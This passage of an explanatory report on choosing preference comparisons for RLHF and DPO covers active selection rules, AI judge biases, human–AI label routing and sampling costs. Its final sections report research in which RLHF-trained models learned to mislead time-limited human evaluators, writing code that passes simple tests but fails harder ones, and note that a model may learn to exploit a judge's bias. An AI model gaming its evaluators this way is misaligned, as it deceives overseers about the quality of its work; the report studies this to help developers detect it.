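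Smaller batches also worked better, because the reward model could redirect the search more often. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only minutes. A data company that delivers once a week can't easily provide such small batches. The smallest contract in the earlier estimate, 50,000 comparisons over six weeks, is more than 8,000 per batch.

Every method became more efficient when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons are easy for the reward model that supplied their labels, since it gives each response a score. A person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation, so the gain may not carry over to human annotators. Shen and colleagues also did not test whether the reward models they trained would produce better language models.

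### The case for large gaps

Melikidze and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for DPO. They build on the idea that a pair's usefulness depends more on the difference in quality between the two responses than on how good they are. A pair with one good and one bad answer gives a clear direction for training, while two excellent answers mostly give noise.

Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, generated responses to about 60,000 prompts. The ensemble gave each response a score with an upper and a lower bound. After each batch of 64 prompts, an AI judge labelled the selected pairs by rating every response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average rating became the preferred one.

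To see how the rules differ, suppose the ensemble scores response A at 2 ± 0.5 points, response B at −2 ± 0.5, and response C at 0.5 ± 1.5.

InfoMax selects only for uncertainty. It picks A and C because A's chance of beating C could be anywhere from 38% to 97%. Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each response within its bounds and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again to pick a second. It also picks A and C, since B has no chance of scoring highest.

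The two new rules favor pairs with a large gap in score. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest best-case difference, which is A over B by 5 points. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) picks the highest-scoring response in one random draw of the scores and the lowest-scoring response in another, so it always includes B and usually pairs it with A.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of pairs, and separately trained a reward model. The benchmark gain below is the average improvement, on a scale from 0 to 1, across four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat quality. RewardBench 2 evaluates the reward model.

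| Selection rule | Average rating, preferred and rejected | Benchmark gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 and 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (pure uncertainty) | 3.7 and 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS (two strong responses) | 4.9 and 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMin (best and worst of all 30, after rating them all) | 4.9 and 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS | 4.8 and 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
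| DeltaUCB | 4.7 and 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (fixed large and small model) | 4.5 and 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB found gaps almost as wide as MaxMin's, but had the judge rate only two responses per prompt instead of 30. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, InfoMax or DTS. InfoMax scored low partly because it kept picking responses from small, older models. These models are erratic, so their responses have the most uncertain scores.

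The headline figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and kept the ones that did best on the benchmarks, while random selection had no such settings to tune. When they repeated the two new rules with five random seeds, the average benchmark gains were lower, at +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB. Both gains are still more than double the random result, and the standard deviation was only 0.006, so the advantage for DPO is real in this setting.

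Reward modelling showed no clear advantage over random selection. Over the same five seeds, the RewardBench 2 gains averaged +0.277 and +0.282, practically the same as the +0.278 from the single random run. Learning was also slower, and it took about 40,000 selected pairs to match the reward model trained on the full original dataset.

Much of the benchmark gain also comes from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses. Without it, the average gain is 0.036 for random selection, 0.083 for DRTS and 0.067 for DeltaUCB. The new rules still gain more than random selection, but by a much smaller margin.

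### Why a fixed pairing did best for DPO

DeltaQwen used no labels and had the highest benchmark gain. It always pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion version, and treats the larger model's response as the better one. But a reward model trained on the same pairs did far worse than one trained on random pairs.

Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. This could explain both results. With these pairs, DPO trains a model to write more like the large model and less like the small one, which is useful if the model isn't yet as capable as the large one. Picking up the large model's style along with its accuracy does little harm.

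A reward model has to score responses from many sources. If it is trained only on responses from these two models, it can fit the data by recognising their styles, without learning to spot factual errors. It then has little basis for choosing between two fluent responses when one is wrong, or for comparing responses from a third model.

The result for DPO also looks weaker without AlpacaEval 2, which accounts for DeltaQwen's lead over DRTS. On the remaining tests, DeltaQwen's average gain is 0.077, slightly below that of DRTS. DeltaQwen also does worse than random selection with two other training methods that learn directly from pairs. Its gain with IPO is +0.098, compared with +0.123 for random selection, and its gain with SimPO is +0.145, compared with +0.166.

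Even so, a developer who wants only a more capable chat model should try a free pairing like this before paying for comparisons. Such a pairing can't replace annotators for learning what people value, because a larger model isn't necessarily kinder, more cautious or closer to what a particular group of users wants.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against elaborate selection. It studies online DPO, in which the current model writes all the candidate responses and immediately trains on the resulting comparisons. Its selection rule first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's responses were least predictable, and then chose the pairs from those prompts with the largest margins implied by DPO.

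They tested the rule on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Reward models and several versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels. They mainly measured how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's.

The rule gave no consistent advantage over random selection, which had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. On general instructions with the largest model, random selection reached 55% with GPT-5 as the judge and 58% with GPT-5-mini. The selection rule reached 49% and 52%, so the model had barely improved on its starting point.

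Each cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds instead of 9. Most of the extra time went on generating more candidates and scoring them.

The rule did seem to help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B, a small model, was trained for harmlessness, random selection sometimes severely degraded it. Its average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points with one reward model and 12.4 with another, but hardly changed under the selection rule. In one run of this model that the researchers examined closely, responses got shorter until all 16 sampled were empty, yet the reward model still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time.

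But there were only three runs for each combination. The 9.6-point fall has a standard deviation of 15.9, as would happen if one run lost about 30 points and the other two were stable. The protection disappeared in other combinations. On general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods with one reward model, and with another reward model, a Llama model collapsed under the selection rule but not under random selection. The researchers treat the protection as a niche benefit.

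Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned so much before this stage that almost any sample of their responses provides what DPO needs. That may be right for small models and common tasks, but they tested only one selection rule and note that results could differ for much larger models and in areas such as coding. By contrast, Ji, He and Gu report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* that their version of DPO matched ordinary DPO with about half as many preference queries.

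Ji and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed by a more theoretical version of their method grows no faster than d²/Δ², ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of features and Δ is the gap in quality between the best response and the alternatives. Halving the gap can therefore quadruple the number of queries, which suggests that reducing the number of queries will be harder as candidate responses become more alike.

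### What could reconcile the studies

The findings disagree partly because the researchers took the margin from different sources. Yang and colleagues and Oh and colleagues used the margin of the model in training. A large margin then means that the model already strongly favours one response, so training on a label that picks the same response changes the model little.

ActiveUltraFeedback used a separate ensemble to predict the quality gap between responses. The model later trained on the pairs started with every DPO margin at zero, so at first a label on a pair with a large gap carried as much weight as any other. Choosing pairs with large margins can therefore help when the margins come from a separate reward model, even though it can hurt when they come from the model being trained.

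This also makes the negative result less surprising. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested ends by choosing the pairs with the largest margins according to the model in training, which Yang and colleagues had found to be worse than choosing at random. Training also began with the model identical to its reference, so at first every margin was zero and the rule had no meaningful way to rank the pairs.

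The candidate pool probably matters just as much. Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS with different sets of models:

| Models that supplied the responses | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

With only the large models, nearly all the benefit disappears because there are few bad responses to contrast with the good ones. Eight samples from a single model, as in the small-margin experiments, probably differ even less. A large-gap rule would have few useful pairs to choose from, and the widest predicted gaps may come from length or formatting. A developer could widen the gaps by adding responses from weaker models, but comparisons with those responses provide less information about the mistakes the current model makes.

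The best selection method also depends on what is being trained. A reward model has to rank all kinds of responses, so it benefits from the variety that random selection provides, while DPO benefits more from a consistent direction. The benefit of selection also varies among methods that train directly on pairs. With SimPO, random selection gained 0.166 and DRTS gained 0.181, a difference about as large as the standard deviation across repeated SimPO runs. Switching from DPO to SimPO improved the random result by 0.120, more than switching from random selection to DRTS did under DPO, although most of the improvement came from AlpacaEval 2. DRTS still reached its best performance with fewer pairs.

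Label noise is harder to assess, because most of these studies used labels from reward models or AI judges, which lack ordinary human noise. These models can give a definite, repeatable answer to a near tie, though the answer may reflect their biases. People disagree on near ties and take longer over them, so switching to human labels would probably hurt the small-margin rule most and the large-gap rule least. The switch might also make the large-gap rule less valuable, because if annotators nearly always confirm the ensemble's prediction, the developer is paying for answers it could have guessed.

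Rules that combine uncertainty with variety, such as D-optimal design or BAL-PM, are the best-supported choice for training a reward model. For a single round of DPO with responses from many different models, choosing pairs with large predicted gaps looks better. When all the candidates come from one strong model, no rule has a convincing record with human labels, so random selection is a reasonable default. Han and colleagues' criterion, which chooses pairs for their effect on the DPO-trained model, is a candidate for that case, but it still needs to be tested against strong alternatives on language models.

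### Judging whether selection paid off

A random baseline is only fair if it draws on the same candidates and uses the same number of labels as the selection rule. If DRTS chose from 30 models' responses while the baseline drew random pairs from one model, for example, DRTS could do better because of its pool of responses rather than its rule. A developer that tunes the rule's settings should choose them on different tests from the ones it reports.

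Several runs are necessary because small differences are common and some runs collapse. Suppose win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With three runs of each method, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be chance. With ten runs of each, the threshold falls to about three.

The cost of computing matters much more when labels are cheap, so the 20-fold slowdown is a strong argument against selecting pairs for an AI judge but a weak one against selecting them for people. If each of the 625 training steps in the online DPO experiments needed its own selection cycle, the rule would add about 30 hours on one graphics processor, or $90 at an assumed $3 an hour. If the run used 10,000 human comparisons at $1 each, the rule would only have to save 90 of them to pay for itself. If an AI judge made the comparisons at one cent each, the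 rule would have to save 9,000.

The same reasoning applies to generating candidates. ActiveUltraFeedback used about 600 processor-hours to collect 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and another 32 to run the selection loop. For 10,000 prompts, the same work would take roughly 105 hours, or $316 at the same rate. If 10,000 selected pairs could replace 60,000 random ones, the developer would save at least $50,000 in human comparisons. Using the ten-model pool would cut the cost of generation further and keep most of the benefit.

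Nobody has shown that this saving holds with human annotators. The four studies of small margins, moderate margins, large gaps and online DPO all used labels from reward models or AI judges. The BAL-PM test used people's judgments, but it reused comparisons collected for another purpose. A developer could run a pilot that sends a few thousand selected pairs and the same number of random pairs to the same annotators, mixed together so that the annotators don't know which is which. It could then train one model on each set and have people compare the two models' responses to new prompts.

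The pilot should also record how long each judgment takes. If the selected pairs take 25% longer than the random ones, the rule has to reduce the number of comparisons by 20% to keep total annotation time the same.

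## Deciding which comparisons an AI judge can make

At the prices in the first section, $10,000 buys between 1,000 and 10,000 human comparisons or more than a million AI ones. A developer with an AI judge can therefore label almost every pair worth generating, and only has to decide which pairs still need a human label. That depends mostly on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Random error and bias

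Suppose an AI judge is wrong on 10% of pairs. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three attempts is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. The developer may not need repeated attempts, because a reward model averages over many similar pairs. Random mistakes shrink the score margins it learns (a true margin of 2.4 would be learned as about 1.6), but the better response still scores higher.

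Now suppose the judge is wrong on the same 10% of pairs every time, perhaps because it favours long answers. Asking it to judge those pairs again doesn't correct the errors. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains 10,000 wrong labels, and a set of a million contains 100,000. The reward model learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

When an AI judge is biased, a few human answers can be more useful than any number of its labels. Say 60% of people prefer the shorter response in a certain kind of pair, but the judge picks it only 50% of the time. The judge's estimate is off by 10 percentage points however many labels the developer collects. A random sample of 24 human answers has a standard error of 10 points, so it is about as accurate as unlimited labels from the judge. If the judge were off by only 2 points, matching it would take 600 human answers. The size of the bias matters far more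 than the number of AI labels, so it's worth measuring first.

### Why more labels don't reveal the bias

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two biases that developers still test for. Most judges in that study favoured whichever response came first, and judges also favoured longer responses that were no clearer or more accurate. Newer judges are less biased overall. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found an overall bias rate of 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge with a low overall rate can still have a high rate for one bias, as OpenAI's o4-mini did, with 12% overall but 30.5% for length.

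Developers can check for position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Length bias is harder to correct. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that developers can't estimate both the quality of each response and a length bonus in the Bradley–Terry model from comparisons alone, so they can't use comparisons alone to work out how much to subtract for length.

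Suppose the judge's choices imply that a long response is one point above a short one. The long response could be one point better, with no length bias; the two could be equally good, with a one-point bias; or the long one could be one point worse, with a two-point bias. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. Comparing these responses with others doesn't help, because the developer can always offset a change in the assumed bias by changing the assumed quality of every long response. In the researchers' tests, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of the gap came from bias and how much from quality. A reward model's scores are more constrained because they depend on shared features, but the same offset is possible if those features capture length.

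One of two solutions Xu and colleagues offer is for a developer to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. Because the versions are equal in quality, the judge's choice directly measures its length bias. In a similar test with pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer every time.

The other way is to collect a few trusted labels and correct for length only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected ones. Length is sometimes a real sign of quality, so correcting for it can make the results worse. On one set of summaries with human ratings, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. With ten or more trusted labels, the check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although the sample can rule out only failure rates above about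 6%. The check also blocked many useful corrections. With 40 labels, it allowed a useful correction only 59% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on sets of 30 answers, five of which were fully correct. Five cheap judges found 50% to 80% of the correct answers before the correction and 76% to 100% after it. Most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five without the correction. This is encouraging, but the answers were lists of true and false statements, and Opus 4.8 judged only one set. A judge that can spot a false statement under padding may still rate tone or caution differently from users.

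### Learning which pairs need a person

If an AI judge does well on some pairs and badly on others, a developer can send people only the pairs it judges badly. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router called HyPER to do this. Miranda (2024) explains the steps in *Hybrid preferences*, a post for the research institute Ai2.

The researchers first built MultiPref, the dataset whose response times proved hard to use. It has more than 10,000 pairs, each labeled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They could therefore make many mixed datasets by using the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest. They trained reward models on such mixtures and scored them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

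They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the score of a mixture without training on it. Its inputs are counts of the human-labelled pairs with particular characteristics, such as a long prompt or two very similar responses. To choose a mixture for a new dataset, the router simulates many candidates, predicts a score for each, and picks the one with the highest prediction.

The router can send only part of a category to people because the predicted gain is quadratic in the number of human labels. If the gain were linear, each extra human label on a complex prompt would add the same amount, so the best choice would be to send either all complex prompts to people or none. Suppose instead that n human labels on complex prompts are predicted to add 0.004n − 0.000001n² points. The gain peaks at 4 points with 2,000 labels, and further labels lower it.

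The chosen mixtures produced reward models that scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than models trained on only human or only AI labels. On MultiPref, the mixture beat the fully human version with people labelling only about 37% of the pairs. The router also worked on datasets it hadn't seen, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. At $5 a comparison, having people label 37% of 10,000 pairs would cost $18,500, compared with $50,000 for all of them.

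Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for the model. If so, the most complex prompts need experts or better tools, and paying ordinary annotators to label them would waste money.

The researchers optimised the router for RewardBench and also used RewardBench as the main test of whether it worked. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, the advantage was only 2% to 3%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably carry over to newer benchmarks. The 2% to 3% figure is therefore probably the better guide to how much the router helps. The router also needs a training set in which people have labelled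 every pair, so it saves money only if the developer reuses it on later data.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which an AI judge labels every comparison, the developer trains a reward model on those labels, and people correct the labels that the reward model's scores suggest are wrong. This should work well for random mistakes, which stand out against a consistent pattern, but less well for bias. If the judge always favours long answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and the wrong labels look normal. The developer should therefore also have people label some of the pairs on which the judge and the reward model confidently agree.

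### When an informative comparison reveals the judge's bias

The selection rules in earlier sections assume that the answers come from the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, work out what changes when most answers come from a judge. They assume that

judge's margin = human margin + judge's deviation

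and that the deviation is a weighted sum of features, like the human score. The developer has to estimate both sets of weights, using many judge labels and a smaller number of human ones.

Checking the judge in advance isn't enough, because selection changes which pairs it judges. Suppose a judge overstates how often people prefer the longer response by 10 percentage points on casual questions and understates it by 10 on technical ones. In an evenly mixed sample, these errors cancel and the judge looks accurate. If a selection rule then takes 80% of its pairs from technical questions, the judge understates the preference by 6 points on average.

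Selection can also favour pairs whose answers can't separate the two sets of weights. The information that remains about human preferences after allowing for the judge's deviation is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

where A is the Fisher information about the human weights if the developer already knew the deviation, D is the same for the deviation's weights, and C measures how far the two affect the answers in the same way.

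When every pair in a set has the same accuracy gap and the same length gap, and the judge's answers are all equally hard to predict, the information about accuracy depends on how often the more accurate response is also the longer one. If it is always longer, the answers reveal only the sum of the accuracy weight and the length bias, so all the information about accuracy alone is lost. If it is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, none is lost. With a 90/10 split, 64% is lost. A rule based only on A would rate all three sets as equally good.

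Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), chooses pairs by the information that remains. Like Han and colleagues' criterion, it gives more weight to errors that would change what the trained language model writes. Du and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a correct model of the deviation, the quantity NAOD minimises is the lowest loss that any estimation method can reliably achieve from the chosen pairs.

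### When the bias model is wrong

In practice the developer has to learn what the deviation looks like from past pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. Du and colleagues show that the expected loss is then approximately

Φ/n + K/m

where n is the number of new judge labels and m is the number of past pairs. Φ measures how precisely the design would work with a perfect bias model, and K measures how much damage errors in that model do. NAOD can have a lower Φ than a simpler design but a higher K.

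They tested this in a simulation with 960 new judge labels and 960 new human labels. The simpler design ignored the bias when choosing pairs but corrected for it in the final estimate. It did better than NAOD with 240 or 480 past pairs, about equally well with 960, and worse with 1,920. The simpler design is therefore the better starting point for a developer without many doubly labelled pairs.

Leaving the bias out of the estimate was much worse. In another simulation, people were evenly split on every pair, but the judge picked the first response 60% of the time. Ignoring this bias made the loss about 39 times as high as including the right correction. Adding an unnecessary second correction raised the loss by only 9%, but a bias model flexible enough to fit any answer raised it almost sixfold, because the judge's labels then gave no information about people's preferences.

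The test on real data used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and stored verdicts from 17 judges, all older open-weight models such as Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. The researchers tried 15 budgets, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each on 15 random splits of the data.

| Method of choosing pairs for the judge | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
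|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain answer | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Same goal as NAOD, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Regret here is an estimate of how far the resulting language model would be from one trained on a reference reward model, which the researchers fitted to a separate set of human choices. NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than the matched design's and 18.9% lower than D-optimal design's. NAOD helped most with the judges whose bias was hardest to tell apart from human preferences, and barely helped with Llama 3 70B Instruct. Its advantage shrank as the number of judge labels grew. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human ones, D-optimal design had slightly lower regret than NAOD, though the difference could be due to chance.

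NAOD beat random selection by only 0.05 percentage points in predicting human choices, a difference that could be chance, and the researchers didn't train a language model. The budgets also leave out 8,703 past comparisons with human labels, which every method shared. That is 17 times the largest human budget in the test, and would cost at least $8,703 at $1 each. For now, the theory is the more valuable part of this work. A developer can act on it cheaply by giving the judge plenty of pairs in which the better response is shorter or plainer.

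### Experts for the confusing cases

Google's advertising team had a similar problem with a different kind of label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how the team trained models to recognise ads that break its policies, such as clickbait.

A language model first uses a written description of clickbait to label a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless. The system sorts the ads under each label into groups of similar ads and looks for places where clickbait and harmless groups overlap. It sends experts pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels from these overlaps. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads. The team randomly sets aside some of the expert labels for testing and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The team repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts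 as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The team compared this with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels and measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowdsourced labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
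| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot, although the experts agreed with each other at 0.81 and 0.78. The smaller model only matched its earlier results, but with far fewer labels.

It isn't clear how much of this came from choosing confusing cases. The expert labels were also much better, since the crowdworkers' labels agreed with them at only 0.59 and 0.41. The selected set was also more balanced, with about 40% of its ads breaking the policy, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced set. A fair test would have the experts label the same number of randomly chosen ads, preferably with a similar balance. Krause and Chang say the method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when label quality is above 0.8.

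The task was also to classify each ad as breaking the policy or not, and experts mostly agree even on the confusing cases. When experts compare two responses, the confusing cases include near ties, where one expert's answer is weak evidence of which response is better. The method should carry over best to preferences that follow a written standard, such as whether a response gives dangerous medical advice.

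### How laboratories divide the work

No leading laboratory appears to have published what share of its comparisons people made in 2026. The available accounts suggest that developers now often use human judgment earlier in training, through principles and examples. Anthropic described three steps for aligning Claude in 2026: training on synthetic documents that fit its constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), training on demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied environments. All three reduced misaligned behaviour in its tests. The first two don't require anyone to compare two responses, though the third could still use comparisons.

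The AI company Skywork has published a much more detailed account. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from 40 million existing pairs and kept 26 million to train their reward models. People carefully checked a small set of pairs. The researchers tested the current reward model on this set and retrieved similar unlabelled pairs, eight for each pair the model got wrong and only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

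In a smaller test of one round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Adding human-labelled examples to the AI judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labelling.

The human advantage depended heavily on how people worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the researchers' data subsets. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, in which they also used search engines, ran code and consulted language models. A person's quick judgment may therefore be no better than an AI judge's, so it's usually worth giving people the time and tools to check the pairs they are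 sent.

### Setting up and maintaining the division

A developer should begin with a sample of trusted human comparisons, some on random pairs and some on pairs that the selection rule picks, since a judge can be accurate on the random pairs but biased on the selected ones. Several people should judge at least some of the pairs, because the judge's score is hard to interpret unless the developer knows how often people agree. If two people agree 75% of the time, the simple model from the first section implies that even a judge that always picked the better response would match one person's answer only about 85% of the time, so a judge that scores 80% is close to the limit.

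The next step is to calibrate the judge separately for each kind of prompt, with the answers in both orders, and on short and long versions of the same content. The examples in the judge's prompt also need checking. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that when most examples showed an answer being accepted, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. Balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four sets of them fixed this. That judge accepted or rejected single answers, and nobody has tested whether pairwise judges have the same problem.

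If we know how often an AI judge makes each kind of error, we can correct totals based on its verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the estimate instead of treating verdicts as true. For example, if a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and accepts 62% overall, then 60% of the answers are good. But this doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so it is more useful for evaluating a model than for training one. Even for evaluation, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*.

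The results of the calibration then determine who labels what:

| Result on the trusted sample | Who should label similar pairs |
|---|---|
| The judge matches people about as well as they match each other | AI judge |
| The judge's answer changes from one attempt to the next | AI judge, several attempts |
| The judge errs consistently in one direction | People, unless a tested correction works |
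| People disagree with each other | Several people, with their answers kept separate |
| Neither the judge nor ordinary annotators know enough | Experts with time and tools |

Human labels make up most of the cost even when people label only a small share of the pairs. If an AI judge labels 90,000 pairs at one cent each and people label 10,000 at $5 each, the judge costs $900 and the human labels cost $50,000. Halving the human share saves about $25,000, while a judge that costs five times as much adds only $3,600. So it makes sense to use the best judge available if this lets the developer safely send fewer pairs to people.

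The developer should repeat the check whenever the judge, its prompt or the model in training changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to judge newer models' responses as a separate property that needs its own test. Two sets of human-labelled pairs help to locate a problem, one that stays fixed and one made of fresh responses from the current model. If agreement falls on the fixed set, the judge or its prompt has got worse. If agreement stays at 82% on the fixed set but is only 74% on the fresh one, the judge probably judges the new responses less accurately. With 400 pairs in each set, an eight-point gap is unlikely to be chance, although the developer should check that people haven't also started to disagree more with each other.

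Developers can detect other signs of drift with few or no new human labels. The judge may reverse more of its verdicts when the order of the responses changes, or pick the longer response more often than it used to. It is more serious if the trained model's win rate keeps rising with the judge but stays flat with people. The model is then probably learning to exploit the judge's bias, and the developer should stop training on the judge's labels until people have judged a fresh sample.

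## Checking what the selection left out

A model trained only on correct labels can still learn the wrong thing if the labels come from an unrepresentative part of the pool. Choosing what to collect based on cost makes this likely. The developer buys few long and technical comparisons because they take time, and stops asking annotators whose unusual preferences look like noise. The developer also throws away ties, which take as long to judge as other pairs but have no winner to train on.

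### How a cheap sample misleads

Suppose each comparison in a pool is between a short answer and a long one. Nine in ten are about everyday questions and cost $1 each to judge. The rest are about technical questions and cost $10 each. People favour the shorter answer in 70% of the everyday comparisons but 30% of the technical ones, where the extra detail is useful. Across the whole pool, they favour the shorter answer in 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%, of comparisons.

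The developer spends $1,000 on 950 everyday comparisons and 5 technical ones, and every annotator answers carefully. The plain average is about 70%, with a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points. Spending a hundred times as much in the same way would cut the standard error to 0.15 points but leave the estimate just as far from 66%.

Weighting each group by its share of the pool removes the bias. But five technical answers now represent a tenth of the pool, and each counts as much as 21 everyday ones. The standard error rises to about 2.4 points, and most of the variance comes from those five answers.

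Survey statisticians have a standard way to split the money. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual page for sampling software, gives the formula: sample each group in proportion to

size × standard deviation of the answers / √cost

A 70/30 split and a 30/70 split have the same standard deviation, so only size and cost matter in this example. The formula gives about 28 everyday comparisons for each technical one, so $1,000 buys about 740 everyday comparisons and 26 technical ones.

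| How the developer spends $1,000 | Everyday | Technical | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cheap, unweighted | 950 | 5 | 69.8% | 1.5 points |
| Mostly cheap, weighted | 950 | 5 | 66% | 2.4 points |
| Simple random sample | about 474 | about 53 | 66% | 2.1 points |
| Size over root cost, weighted | about 740 | about 26 | 66% | 1.8 points |

Even the simple random sample, with little more than half as many answers, is more precise than the mostly cheap sample is after weighting.

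The best split depends on what the developer wants to know. The survey-sampling text *Chapter 3 Stratification* warns that the best allocation for one variable may be far from the best for another. With 26 technical answers, the estimate for technical questions alone has a standard error of 9 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 84 answers and use $840 of the $1,000.

Weighting also can't fix a reward model that is too simple. If the model has a single weight for length, it can at best predict that 66% of people will prefer the shorter answer on every question, including technical ones, where the true figure is 30%. It needs features that let it treat technical questions differently, and enough technical comparisons to learn from.

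### Outputs that are hard to check

A developer could make the technical comparisons cheaper by giving annotators less time, but the labels would no longer be correct, and the errors would favour responses that look right at a glance.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a passage was correct, but the passages averaged about 3,800 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Student programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

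After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the task and the reward, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and by 18 percentage points on programming.

The programming result is easy to explain. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. The reading result is more worrying because the 24-point rise occurred even though the reward model was trained on careful judgments people made without a time limit.

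These were 7-billion-parameter models, now far out of date, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. Newer work confirms that people miss errors in plausible outputs, though it doesn't test whether training makes this worse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

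Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. A developer who tracked only judgments per hour would therefore favour the people and tasks that produced the misses. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defects, though, so the study doesn't show that participants would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes.

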